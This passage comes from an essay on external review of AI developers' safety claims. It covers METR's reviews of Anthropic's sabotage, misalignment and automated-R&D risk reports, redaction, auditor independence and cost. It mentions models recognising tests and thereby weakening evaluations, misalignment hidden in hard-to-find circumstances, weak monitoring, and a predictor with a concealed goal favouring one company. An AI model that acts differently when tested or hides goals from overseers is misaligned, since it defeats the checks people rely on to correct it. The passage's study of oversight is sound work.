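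In the first round, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted Anthropic's conclusion that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage. The second round, in March 2026, was closer to the procedure for the drug predictor. METR (2026) raised a specific doubt about a report on Claude Opus 4.6, that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the tests. Anthropic revised the report and METR reviewed it again. METR (2026) also recorded that Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. In May, METR (2026) found that a different Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, then updated its review to cover Anthropic's planned changes.

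Anthropic's August 2026 report sets out its case on misaligned models as eight numbered claims. Anthropic also lists limitations that serve as defeaters, though it does not call them that. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find.

METR published its review of this case in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring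 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If Anthropic had asked a panel for an exemption by claiming that its models weren't misaligned, this review would have supported a refusal, even though the reviewers believed the overall risk was low. The panel could have accepted the narrower claim that the models of July 2026 weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but that claim would need new evidence for every stronger model.

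The reviewers' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the models or the company's systems. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

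The exchange worked reasonably well in the first two stages. Anthropic stated its claims in a form others could challenge, and METR's doubts were specific enough to answer. But Anthropic had no legal duty to answer them, no independent body ruled on whether its answers were good enough, and the company lost nothing if a doubt was left unresolved.

### Secrecy, capture, cost and expertise

Reviewers' access has since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The company explained that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so it shows evaluators the evidence and lets them publish their conclusions.

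The limits of this arrangement became clear within a month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's public report in August had said that AI sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report would have had less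 reason to suspect this.

Some secrecy is reasonable. The drug predictor's training data might include patients' records, which the patients' group has no right to publish. A workable rule would let the developer keep evidence from the public but not from the panel, and give the developer no credit for evidence the panel hasn't seen. The panel could also list what was withheld from the public and say whether its decision depended on that evidence, much as METR described the redacted evidence as far as it was allowed to.

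Developers may worry that reviewers will leak their secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by codenames, but it reports that outsiders attacked its systems twice this year (METR, 2026). In March they stole a key for using public models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considered both incidents near misses. These incidents strengthen the case for on-site audits.

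In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR's staff have friends at AI companies and share a building with some of the companies' employees. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It has about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

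METR discloses many of these ties, and its October review was critical. But Gyges is right that a reviewer with no legal authority depends on the company's goodwill, and a regulator shouldn't have to rely on the character of particular reviewers. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

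A claim about goals is harder to recheck than a chimney, but the panel could check auditors' work in a similar way by secretly including copies with planted shifts among the predictors it sends them. It would soon notice an auditor who cleared them all.

This would be expensive. In late 2025, METR (2025) was seeking about $5 million for each of its main lines of work, including risk assessment, for the following year. That is slightly more than the FDA's fee for one drug application, and a start-up selling a drug predictor probably couldn't pay it. The panel could charge fees in proportion to revenue, so that large developers paid most of the cost, or it could let small firms sell under the agent rules without applying.

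Money wouldn't immediately produce more people able to do the work, and a panel that can't find enough of them should hear fewer applications rather than examine each one less carefully. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported a related view of Anthropic's new arrangement from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face. Solaiman thinks access isn't enough because evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

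In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of procedure. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, so outside investigators should spend less time checking claims and more time producing evidence by forming and testing their own hypotheses, as scientists do. They should also publish as much of that evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the company.

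The claim about the drug predictor is precise enough to test, which answers part of this objection. But a developer will choose a claim that it expects to survive, and testing only that claim could miss a goal that affects something else. The panel should pay some investigators to look for problems that neither side has raised. If they find that the predictor consistently makes one company's compounds look safer, the panel should treat this as a new doubt, even though the developer's claim was only about how the model responds to being told the consequences of its answers.
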